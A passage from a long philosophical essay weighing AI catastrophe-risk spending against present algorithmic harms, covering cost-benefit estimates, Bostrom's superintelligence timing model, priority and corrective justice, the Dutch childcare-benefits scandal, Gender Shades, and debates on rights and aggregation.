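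3. **Lives.** A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
4. **Money.** They multiply those lives by the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $7 million. This is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

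The product is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is enough to exceed the cost. These inputs are deliberately cautious. With a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the total benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

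The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of a thousand worlds like ours, but they admit that they don't have room to defend this fully. This implies that $400 billion would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk. If the true cut were 0.05 points, the package would fail the cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs, though it would still pass with the higher value of life and lower discount rate.

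Other inputs can be disputed too. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and they accept that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones. They also value a life more highly than some health economists would. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely above the cost. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, which they consider outdated, the package as a whole would cost more than its benefit.

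AI is also only a small part of the package, at most $10 billion, so the package as a whole could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending were wasted. On the cautious figures, the benefits to living Americans would cover that $10 billion if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 50,000. Many AI ethics critics think the whole risk is smaller than that. They could accept every value judgement in the calculation and still reject the AI spending.

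Future people do matter to how far a government should go. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy built on the overwhelming importance of future generations would justify extreme sacrifices now, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. Such a policy would also fund refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, though these do little for most people alive today. Counting future people also changes which dangers take priority. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that such a war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. Someone who cares only about the living therefore has more reason to worry about nuclear war, relative to AI, than a longtermist does.

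Ord gives several reasons to prevent existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020), and only one of them concerns the number of future lives. One of the others is that such a catastrophe could kill everyone alive. Another is that each generation inherits knowledge and institutions that took thousands of years to build, and a generation that let them end would fail the people who handed them down. He also suggests that a civilisation that gambles with its own survival is reckless, as a person can be, and that humanity may matter more if there is no other intelligent life in the universe. These four reasons don't depend on whether the future contains a billion people or 10²⁴. But only the first is strictly about living people, and it is hard to say how much spending an obligation to past generations would justify.

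### When the danger is near

The case for preventing an AI catastrophe depends more on future people the later the catastrophe is expected. One in 2200 would kill almost nobody who is alive now, so the reason to prevent it has to be the people born later. If it came within ten years, it would kill nearly everyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that about 94% of Americans now alive will still be alive in a decade if no catastrophe occurs. A safety researcher who expects the danger soon can therefore fear for herself and her children without holding any view about distant generations.

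Some researchers describe AI catastrophe as a threat to people alive today. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade" and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that he was giving his personal view, not a company estimate, and that he thought the risk from existing models was low.

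If Hubinger is right, the expected death toll among people alive today is more than 800 million, and a project that removed one ten-thousandth of the danger would reduce the risk by the funder's figure of 1 in 100,000. But his estimate is one researcher's opinion, and nobody can check it against a record of similar events. Geoffrey Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable". An essay in Prospect objects that journalists treated it as authoritative because it came from someone who builds the technology. The essay quotes Emily Bender, who wants many other kinds of expertise to inform the debate, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and warns that regulating for a "future fantasy" distracts from governing existing technology.

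These objections are about how likely the catastrophe is, whose judgement to trust and what the warnings distract from, not about the moral weight of future people. Coxon and Hubinger fear for people now alive, and Bender and Stilgoe want to protect the same people from companies with too much power.

### The case for going faster

Caring only about living people can also be a reason to build advanced AI sooner. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His longtermist work contains the best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed, but here he considers only what would be best for people who already exist.

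His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

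(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and P(t) the chance that a launch in year t kills everyone. Life expectancy is then

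E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. If safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r, life expectancy is highest when people wait until the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

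and then launch. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, people should wait a little over nine years. Starting from 20%, they should wait about eight months, and from 10% they should launch at once. At the threshold, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have benefited from launching immediately.

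A 19% risk of killing everyone means 1.5 billion expected deaths, and Bostrom accepts it only because he expects so many deaths from waiting. His constant death rate exaggerates those deaths in the near term. At a rate of 1 in 40, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year, but the actual figure is 62 million, or 170,000 a day. With the actual rate in the formula, the highest risk he could accept is about 6%, though it would rise as today's population aged.

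Bostrom tests other assumptions. Discounting later years of life at 3% lowers the threshold from 19% to 15%. Aversion to risk also favours waiting, but the prospect of a much better life after the launch favours launching sooner. He argues that giving priority to the worst off also favours launching sooner, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, and says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

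Binder (2021) had already reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finding that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

### Replies to the argument for speed

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this conclusion abhorrent. He objects first to leaving out future generations. He also doesn't think Bostrom can escape responsibility by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom does stress that deciding on the best timeline overall would mean considering other important factors.

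Häggström's second objection works even if only living people count. Bostrom measures their interests mostly in years and quality of life, but people also care about what happens after they die. Häggström cares about future generations himself, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but the point is a good one. A grandmother who wants her grandchildren to grow up, and to have grandchildren of their own, may reject a gamble that would increase her life expectancy. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents to live. That reply doesn't cover the wish that humanity should continue. (Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about whether people consent to the risk.)

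Under the first model, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would also count as beneficial, because average life expectancy would still rise slightly. Hardly anyone would call that a benefit to living people as a group. Bostrom's later models include risk aversion and priority for the worst off, which are meant to account for some of what this average leaves out.

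### Whether safety work depends on longtermism

The DAIR statement responded to the pause letter partly by attacking longtermism, as if the letter's case depended on it. Much of the early work on AI catastrophe did come from people who cared about the very long term. But someone who rejects longtermism entirely can still support a good deal of safety research if they think the danger is real and that money can reduce it.

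Longtermism makes more difference to whether AI development should be delayed. Suppose that a one-year pause means forgoing cures that would have prevented all 62 million deaths that year. If only people alive today count, the pause is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 130. If 100 trillion future people also count, a cut of 1 in 1.6 million is enough. Most claims about how much a short pause would reduce the risk probably fall between those figures, so two people who agree on the facts could disagree about the pause because they give different weight to future people.

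Even so, support for a long ban doesn't show that someone is a longtermist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching it now at a 99% risk would leave people with an average of 14 more years of life instead of 40, so a ban would be better for the living too, unless safety research could greatly reduce the risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% and wants to wait fifty years can't make that argument on the same assumptions. She needs to give weight to future people, appeal to what living people want for the world after them, or argue that nobody may impose such a gamble on everyone else.

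## Who bears the harm: justice and priority for the worst off

Every calculation so far has counted a death as one death and an accusation as one accusation, whoever suffers it, because a total depends only on the size of the gains and losses. Suppose a fraud detector raises the well-being of a million taxpayers by one point each and lowers that of 30,000 wrongly accused families by 30 points each. Total well-being rises by 100,000 points, so by that measure the detector is worth having, although one group gets all the gains and another bears all the losses.

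Some people would object, on the basis of rights and limits to adding up benefits across people, that no number of trivial gains could justify ruining a family. A milder objection still adds up gains and losses but gives more weight to the families' losses, because the families have less to begin with.

### The priority view

On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Derek Parfit gave the view its name in his lecture "Equality or Priority?" (1991). One simple way to apply it is to take the square root of each person's well-being before adding:

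V = √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ

Raising someone from 4 to 9 adds √9 − √4 = 1. Raising someone from 100 to 121 adds √121 − √100, which is also 1, so five points for the first person count as much as 21 for the second. If the taxpayers in the fraud detector case start at 100 and the families at 36, the weighted gains come to about 50,000 and the weighted losses to about 107,000, so the detector now makes things worse.

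The priority view gives more weight to a gain in well-being when it goes to someone who is worse off. Utilitarians don't add this weight, though they agree that $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Measuring well-being instead of money already accounts for that. The priority view also differs from valuing equality for its own sake. If a banker loses his savings and nobody gains, the gap between rich and poor narrows. Someone who values equality this way has to see something good in that, but on the priority view there is nothing good about it.

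The square root is only one possible weighting. A curve that flattens faster gives more priority to the badly off, and at the extreme any benefit to the worst-off person outweighs any benefit to anyone else. The square root gives only limited priority, so raising 21 people from 100 to 101 outweighs raising one person from 4 to 9.

In "Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others" (2009), Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve objected to this view with a case that involves only one person. In a version adapted to the numbers above, someone will wake tomorrow at either 4 or 100, with equal chances, and must choose a treatment tonight. One treatment raises her to 9 if she wakes at 4, and the other raises her to 121 if she wakes at 100. The second has the larger expected gain, 10.5 points against 2.5, and she could sensibly choose it. The square-root sum rates the two as equal, so a doctor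 who followed it would see no reason to give her the one she wants. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this misses the difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people. The objection is good, but it doesn't apply to the fraud detector, because the detector's gains and losses go to different people.

### Distribution, repair and hierarchy

Few AI ethics critics write about weighting functions. Birhane (2021) comes closest in *Algorithmic injustice*, where she wants designers to start from the people a system affects most, and "not solutions that benefit the majority". As a strict ranking rule, this would be stronger than the square-root version. But Birhane offers it as a starting point and says she isn't constructing a theory of ethics in abstract terms. The priority view captures part of what she wants but leaves out a good deal.

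What it leaves out becomes clearer if three claims of justice, which critics often make together, are kept apart.

The distributive claim is that harms from AI fall mainly on people who are already disadvantaged. The AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* argues that AI already poses economic and physical threats that "disproportionately harm society's most vulnerable people". Birhane's examples include a study in which pedestrian-detection software made more errors with dark-skinned people. The priority view captures this complaint well.

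The corrective claim is that whoever causes a harm, or profits from it, owes repair to the person harmed. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that it makes no difference whether a good man has robbed a bad one or the reverse, because the judge looks only at the wrong and the loss. How well off the victim is doesn't matter either. A company that copied a wealthy novelist's books without permission may owe her money, though the priority view would give her claim little weight.

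Structural critics see a harm as the expression of a standing hierarchy that would keep producing harms even if this one were fixed. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, because discrimination elsewhere has left members of the minority less able to repay. The algorithm is accurate, but it passes on the earlier injustice. People disagree about whether to call it biased, and the paper argues against imposing an egalitarian answer. A structural critic can object to the algorithm without settling that question, because the objection doesn't depend on the algorithm being inaccurate. *Not all biases are bad* similarly argues that a medical algorithm can be unjust without any technical bias if people use it in ways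 that undermine equal respect.

Birhane's main criticism is that developers treat bias as a deviation from a correct description of the world, which they can remove by fixing a dataset. She argues that this leaves the social hierarchy in place and the tool's purpose unexamined. Her alternative, relational ethics, draws on Black feminist thought and on ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophy in which people become who they are through others. It holds that people who live with an injustice are better placed to recognise it than distant observers who rely on a dataset.

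The people most affected by an algorithm are often best placed to recognize its harms, but not always. Birhane herself accepts that some algorithmic harms are invisible to both designers and communities, and a family that gets a tax demand can't see the risk score behind it. Starting from the most affected people also doesn't settle what to do when two disadvantaged groups want different things.

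*Understanding AI and power* groups relational ethics with decolonial ethics, as two alternatives to treating ethics as a checklist. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) ground the structural claim in history, arguing that patterns of power established by colonial rule have outlasted it. They identify three forms of these patterns in AI. Algorithmic oppression is the subordination of one group to another through automated decisions. Exploitation covers the poorly paid people who label data, many of them in former colonies, and the testing of unfinished systems in countries with weak legal protection. Dispossession is the transfer of power and assets to a minority through regulation, as when rich countries write rules on AI that poorer ones then have to accept.

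One of their cases is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. They say it tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there, and planned to use them later in the United States and Britain. The Kenyan election came after the 2016 American one, so only the Nigerian election could have been a test for it. They ask why the firm's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies.

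Mohamed and colleagues warn that the theory can oversimplify people's lives by dividing the world into centres of power and peripheries, and that theorists can end up speaking for the oppressed. They also call data labelling a complicated case, since it brings income and flexible work as well as low pay. The three, two of whom worked at DeepMind, call AI safety a critical issue, but complain that an early set of safety principles ignored who would suffer first.

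### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud (DutchNews.nl, 2024). It used a model to score applications for risk so that officials could examine the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International found in "Xenophobic Machines" (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials often demanded repayment of the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake or a missing document. The model helped decide whom officials checked, but strict law and unforgiving officials caused much of the harm.

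About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government recognised just over 43,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, according to the Dutch central government's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). The true number of victims may be lower. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that 20,000 or more people were compensated without good reason. According to NL Times, the finance ministry explained that officials had assumed their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so the government chose to believe parents who said they had received no letter. If NRC is right, at most about 23,000 people were real victims. The funder's invented 30,000 families lie between the two counts.

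All three claims of justice apply, but they depend on different facts. If the tax office had spread the same number of false accusations evenly across incomes and nationalities, the distributive complaint would mostly disappear. The corrective complaint would be just as strong, because each family would still have lost money to a false accusation. The structural complaint would depend on whether the state kept treating people who need benefits as suspects.

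Compensating the victims has been slow and expensive. Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*, a wire report, gives the budget as €11.7 billion, or about €270,000 for each recognised victim, but the average payment after the full assessment was €40,400. The rest has to cover further damage, debts, help for children and running the scheme. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed for further losses, such as a home or a job, and 3,300 had been compensated for them, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). One committee had a queue of 9,000 that would have taken another 15 years to clear, so officials asked those parents to switch to a faster procedure.

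Some losses are hard to repair with any amount of money. The Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023) offered help to victims whose children the authorities had taken into care. In it, a minister, Franc Weerwind, said the government had to take responsibility for its role. Three years later, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the state had still not begun a promised reassessment of all those children's files and would not do so for the time being.

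Courts have also had to decide who is owed repair. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children whose mother had already received €197,092. The children had received fixed payments totaling €22,000, which the state thought was enough. The court found that the state could have foreseen that the whole family would suffer and had paid too little attention to the children's interests, so it owed them compensation for their actual losses. The court called the family an exceptional case, and other children will have to prove their own. Its reasoning was corrective, because it was based on what the state had done to these children and not on how poor they were compared with other children.

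### "Gender Shades" and what a better average hides

In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second test of the same systems in 2019. Both tests measured error rates.

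| System | Everyone, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Microsoft's system was right about 94% of the time on average, but it made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men and misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would not have known about this difference.

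The retest showed that companies could reduce the gap quickly once somebody had measured it. But Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. Later in 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, matching a face to an identity, and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller differences.

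These results are too old to describe current systems, but they help separate two complaints. By the retest, Microsoft had largely solved the problem for someone with a purely distributive complaint, but Birhane would still ask who uses the software and on whom. A face-matching system that works equally well on everyone also makes it easier for the police to track a minority they already watch too closely. In 2022 Microsoft decided to retire the feature that inferred gender from faces, although no error rate had required this.

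### Whittaker's argument about the most privileged person

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, criticised the whole idea of existential risk over who bears the harm, in a Slate interview headed "A.I. Doom Narratives Are Hiding What We Should Be Most Afraid Of". She argues that waiting for a threat to everybody implies that harms to marginalised people "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world". She adds that this is implicit in the structure of the argument, even if nobody says it out loud. Belshaw quotes the interview at length in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, and the text probably comes from the podcast that Slate (2023) first aired on 12 May.

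Her reasoning can be set out like this:

1. AI already threatens or damages the lives of many people, including low-paid workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe.
2. Those who put existential risk first treat a threat as big enough to act on only if it could reach everyone.
3. What a threat to everyone adds to the existing threats is that it also reaches the most privileged.
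4. So they treat harms to other people as if they did not count until the privileged were in danger too.

The third premise is the weak one. Extinction would also add about eight billion deaths, and if everyone counts equally, the most privileged person's death is only one of them. Whittaker's allegation can be tested by asking someone how bad it would be if an AI catastrophe killed the poorest four billion people and spared everybody else. A safety researcher who counts living people equally should think it half as bad as extinction, and far worse than almost anything else. Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe requires five billion deaths, regardless of who dies.

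Longtermists do less well on this test. They would consider the loss of the poorest half of humanity far less bad than extinction if the survivors could rebuild. The same is generally true of the richest half, so this isn't a preference for the privileged, though some longtermist reasoning comes close to one. Nick Beckstead suggested in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and this affects the far future. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off will find that conclusion hard to accept.

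The second premise fits some people better than others. The organisers of the extinction statement said that people must address present harms as well, but Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that she heard this as "Those aren't existential to me." Hinton uses the word to mean a threat to the existence of humanity, while Whittaker uses it to mean a threat to the existence of particular people, which a wrong decision about someone's benefits or medical care can be.

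Another reply accepts Whittaker's concern for the worst off. Extinction would kill them too, and in any lesser disaster, people with money can buy medicine, stored food or a flight to somewhere safer, while a family living on a day's wages can't. Mohamed and colleagues note that risks to peace and security reach conflict zones in developing countries first. Bender similarly predicts that AI will probably hurt elites last. If that is right, an AI catastrophe would begin with the people Whittaker wants to protect, and she would have more reason to prevent it than a billionaire who can take shelter.

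Whittaker would probably answer that there is no such catastrophe to prevent. She told Fast Company that people can still unplug the servers and that she saw no evidence that large models have a "spark of consciousness." Both are claims of fact, and the one about consciousness is irrelevant because a system could do enormous damage without being conscious.

Her argument works better as a criticism of whose warnings people listen to. She observes that women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, were the first to raise specific concerns about AI, and that the press paid attention when Hinton raised different ones. Like the question about Cambridge Analytica, this is a point about attention, and the neglect of one danger doesn't show that the other is imaginary.

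### The worst off in the funder's choice

At the original figures, the priority view does not change the funder's choice. The AI project averts 80,000 expected deaths. To outweigh that, each wrongful accusation would have to be worse than 2.7 deaths, and no reasonable weighting makes it so. If the project cuts the risk by only 1 in a million, it averts 8,000 expected deaths, and giving priority to the worst off can change the answer in either direction. The table counts each family as one person and death as a fall to zero.

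| Who is worse off | Loss to each accused family | Loss to each person killed | Simple sum: families / AI project | Square-root sum: families / AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accused families | 25 → 4 | 100 → 0 | 630,000 / **800,000** | **90,000** / 80,000 |
| The average person on Earth | 100 → 81 | 64 → 0 | **570,000** / 512,000 | 30,000 / **64,000** |

In the first row, the families are poor compared with the people a catastrophe would kill, so giving priority to the worst off means moving money from the AI project to the families. In the second, the families live in a rich country with schools and hospitals, and most of humanity is worse off than they are, so the same principle means moving money to the AI project. A critic who considers the families the worst off is comparing them with their neighbours, but many of them could be well above the middle in a global comparison.

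Measuring well-being over a whole life also helps the AI project. About two billion people alive today are under 15, and a child who dies at five has had less lifetime well-being than nearly any adult whom an official has wrongly accused. A funder may instead think priority should depend on people's prospects, not on how their lives turn out. Cutting risk by 1 in a million barely changes anyone's prospects, and if the starting risk is small, basing priority on prospects halves the AI project's square-root totals. The families then come out ahead in the first row by more than two to one, and the AI project is only just ahead in the second.

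The structural claim can also be used to argue against the families' project. If the benefits office keeps treating claimants as suspects, stopping one algorithm may only delay the accusations until the office buys another. A structural critic might prefer to spend the $100 million on changing the law or on lawyers for claimants.

Corrective justice favours the families at any probability in the table. If the funder is the government that runs the algorithm or the company that sold it, it is like the employer who owes wages, and its first duty is to stop the wrong. A charity that had nothing to do with the algorithm can go back to comparing benefits. An AI developer may likewise have a duty to pay for reducing the danger it creates, but that is a duty to take care. It could never become a debt to the victims of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect it.

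## Rights against total benefit

The priority view still adds up people's gains and losses, so enough small gains to comfortable taxpayers can outweigh a poor family's ruin. Someone who believes in rights may refuse to add them up. A right, in this sense, is a constraint on how others may treat a person, and a larger total benefit does not by itself override it.

Such a constraint is a rule, like that of the funder who protected the families whatever the odds. Even a very heavy weight works differently. Suppose another funder thinks one wrongful accusation is as bad as 1,000 deaths. To her, the 30,000 accusations are as bad as 30 million deaths, so she protects the families at the original figures. But if the AI project cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100, it would avert 80 million expected deaths, and she would fund it instead. Many philosophers don't treat rights as absolute and think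 a big enough disaster justifies breaking one, but even for them, the total makes no difference until it reaches that scale.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called rights "side constraints". They limit what each person may do, rather than setting a goal of minimizing violations. Such a constraint forbids a sheriff from framing an innocent person, even if doing so would stop a mob from lynching five others and so reduce the number of violations.

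This matters for the funder because she accuses nobody. The families' right forbids the benefits office to run the algorithm, however much money it saves. If the funder pays for the AI project instead, she fails to help the families but doesn't violate their rights. To show that she must help them first, their defenders need another principle about how to choose between people who need help. The best-known candidate is that many small or unlikely benefits can't together outweigh one person's grave loss.

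### The case against adding up

John Rawls gave the usual reason for putting rights above total benefit in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A sensible person accepts a painful hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls objected that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person, and so ignore that people are separate. Nozick agreed, adding that no social being exists who could gain from one person's sacrifice. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis making a similar point, that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody in the room feels twice the pain.

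That is true, but someone can add up harms without believing that any single being suffers the total. Two deaths are worse than one even though no one person suffers both. The separateness of persons shows that a gain to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss, but it takes more argument to show that the number of people affected doesn't matter.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. If his hour of pain is as bad as a million spoiled quarter-hours of football, leaving him there causes less total harm once more than a million people are watching. Scanlon thinks the staff should free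 him at once, however large the audience. As a contractualist, he asks which principles people could reasonably reject. He compares their objections one at a time, and no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's.

Strict one-by-one comparison gives the wrong answer in other cases. For example, it favours saving one person from death over saving ten from complete paralysis, because death is the worst thing that would happen to any individual. In "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise known as limited aggregation, in which weaker claims can add up against a stronger one only if each is close enough to it in strength. A weaker claim is close enough if a person may refuse to bear that harm to save a stranger from the greater one. People must put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches don't count against a death.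 Paralysis does count, because a person may refuse to become paralysed to save a stranger.

Limited aggregation rules out the fraud detector that gave a million taxpayers one point of well-being each, since no taxpayer could decently insist on her point if it meant ruining a family. It gives the families a weaker objection to the AI project. Most people would probably say that a mother may refuse to lose her savings, her home and custody of her children to save a stranger's life. If so, ruin is comparable to death, and the number of people on each side matters. If the funder knew that the AI project would save 80,000 lives, she should fund it under limited aggregation. The families' objection therefore has to rest on the fact that those lives are only expected to be saved.

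This compromise, limited aggregation, allows many lesser harms to outweigh a greater one when the two kinds of harm are similar in seriousness. Ten cases of paralysis might then outweigh one death, a thousand lost hands might outweigh ten cases of paralysis, and a million broken fingers might outweigh a thousand lost hands. A few more steps lead to headaches. Yet under limited aggregation, no number of headaches outweighs the death, so a defender has to accept that these choices don't form a consistent ranking from better to worse.

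### Complaints before and after the outcome

Philosophers disagree about when to measure a person's complaint if the outcome is uncertain. Those who take the ex ante approach measure it before anyone knows what will happen, multiplying the size of the possible harm by the person's chance of suffering it. Those who take the ex post approach consider the complaint of whoever will end up worst off, even if nobody can identify that person yet.

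The two approaches lead the funder to different choices on the same facts. Ex ante, each family faces near-certain ruin, while the AI project lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of the eight billion people alive. If ruin is a tenth as bad as death, a family's claim is 10,000 times as strong as any individual's claim to the AI project. When claims differ this much in strength, the number of people on each side doesn't matter, so the funder protects the families. Ex post, a catastrophe kills everyone, and death is worse than a false accusation. The people a catastrophe would kill have the strongest complaint, so the funder chooses the AI project.

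The simple ex post approach is too strict to follow in practice. If an airline opens a new route over an island, there is a tiny chance that a crash will kill an islander, whose death would be far worse than the inconvenience to any passenger of not having the route. The approach would therefore forbid the flights. To avoid this, some supporters give an ex post complaint less weight the less the decision changes the chance that it will arise. The funder's answer then depends on whether the risks to different people are linked.

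| How the funder judges complaints | Strongest claim on the AI project's side | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | A 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping death | Families |
| Ex post, no discount | Death | AI project |
| Ex post with discount, if each person's risk were independent | The almost certain deaths of about 80,000 people | AI project |
| Ex post with discount, if everyone dies or nobody does | Death, discounted by 99.999% | Families |

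In the third row, the number of lives saved would almost certainly be within a thousand of 80,000, just as a million coin tosses give close to half a million heads. The AI project is more like the last row, since it would save everyone or no one.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a general dilemma for contractualism. If people may object to a policy based on its actual outcomes for them, most public policies become hard to justify. If they may object based only on their prospects, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

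### Frick's defence of prospects

Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), using an example that Rüger sets out in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves all of them but permanently paralyses one leg in each child. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, so a guardian who cared only about that child would choose it. Frick thinks a doctor vaccinating all the children should choose it too. About a thousand children will die, but the doctor can truthfully tell each family that the choice was in their own child's best interest. On the ex post approach the doctor should choose the first vaccine, because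 death is worse for the children who would die than a paralysed leg is for any child. Scanlon originally took the ex post approach but later changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

A third vaccine would leave 999,000 children perfectly healthy but is certain to fail for a thousand whom the doctor can name. Frick rejects it because the doctor can't tell those children that it was a good gamble for them. He also favours people in clear danger over people at slight risk. He thinks a mining company should rescue Jones, a trapped miner, rather than cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for a hundred others, although the safety work would save two lives on average.

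Rüger objects that the ex ante approach makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at all the others, leaving 25 people mildly but permanently disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, every contractualist would say you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are painted so that you can't see who is in the weak one. If a disfigured person's well-being is 9.5 out of 10, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the rest. The ex ante approach now favours letting Zeta die, although the paint doesn't change what either choice would do to her.

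Rüger also says that this reasoning reintroduces aggregation. With 20 hostages the same calculation favours saving the person in the weak box, and with 26 it favours letting her die, though the harm to each individual is the same. A defender can accept this and say that the number matters only because it changes everyone's odds. But then the ex ante approach allows many people's minor injuries to justify a death, which contractualists wanted to avoid.

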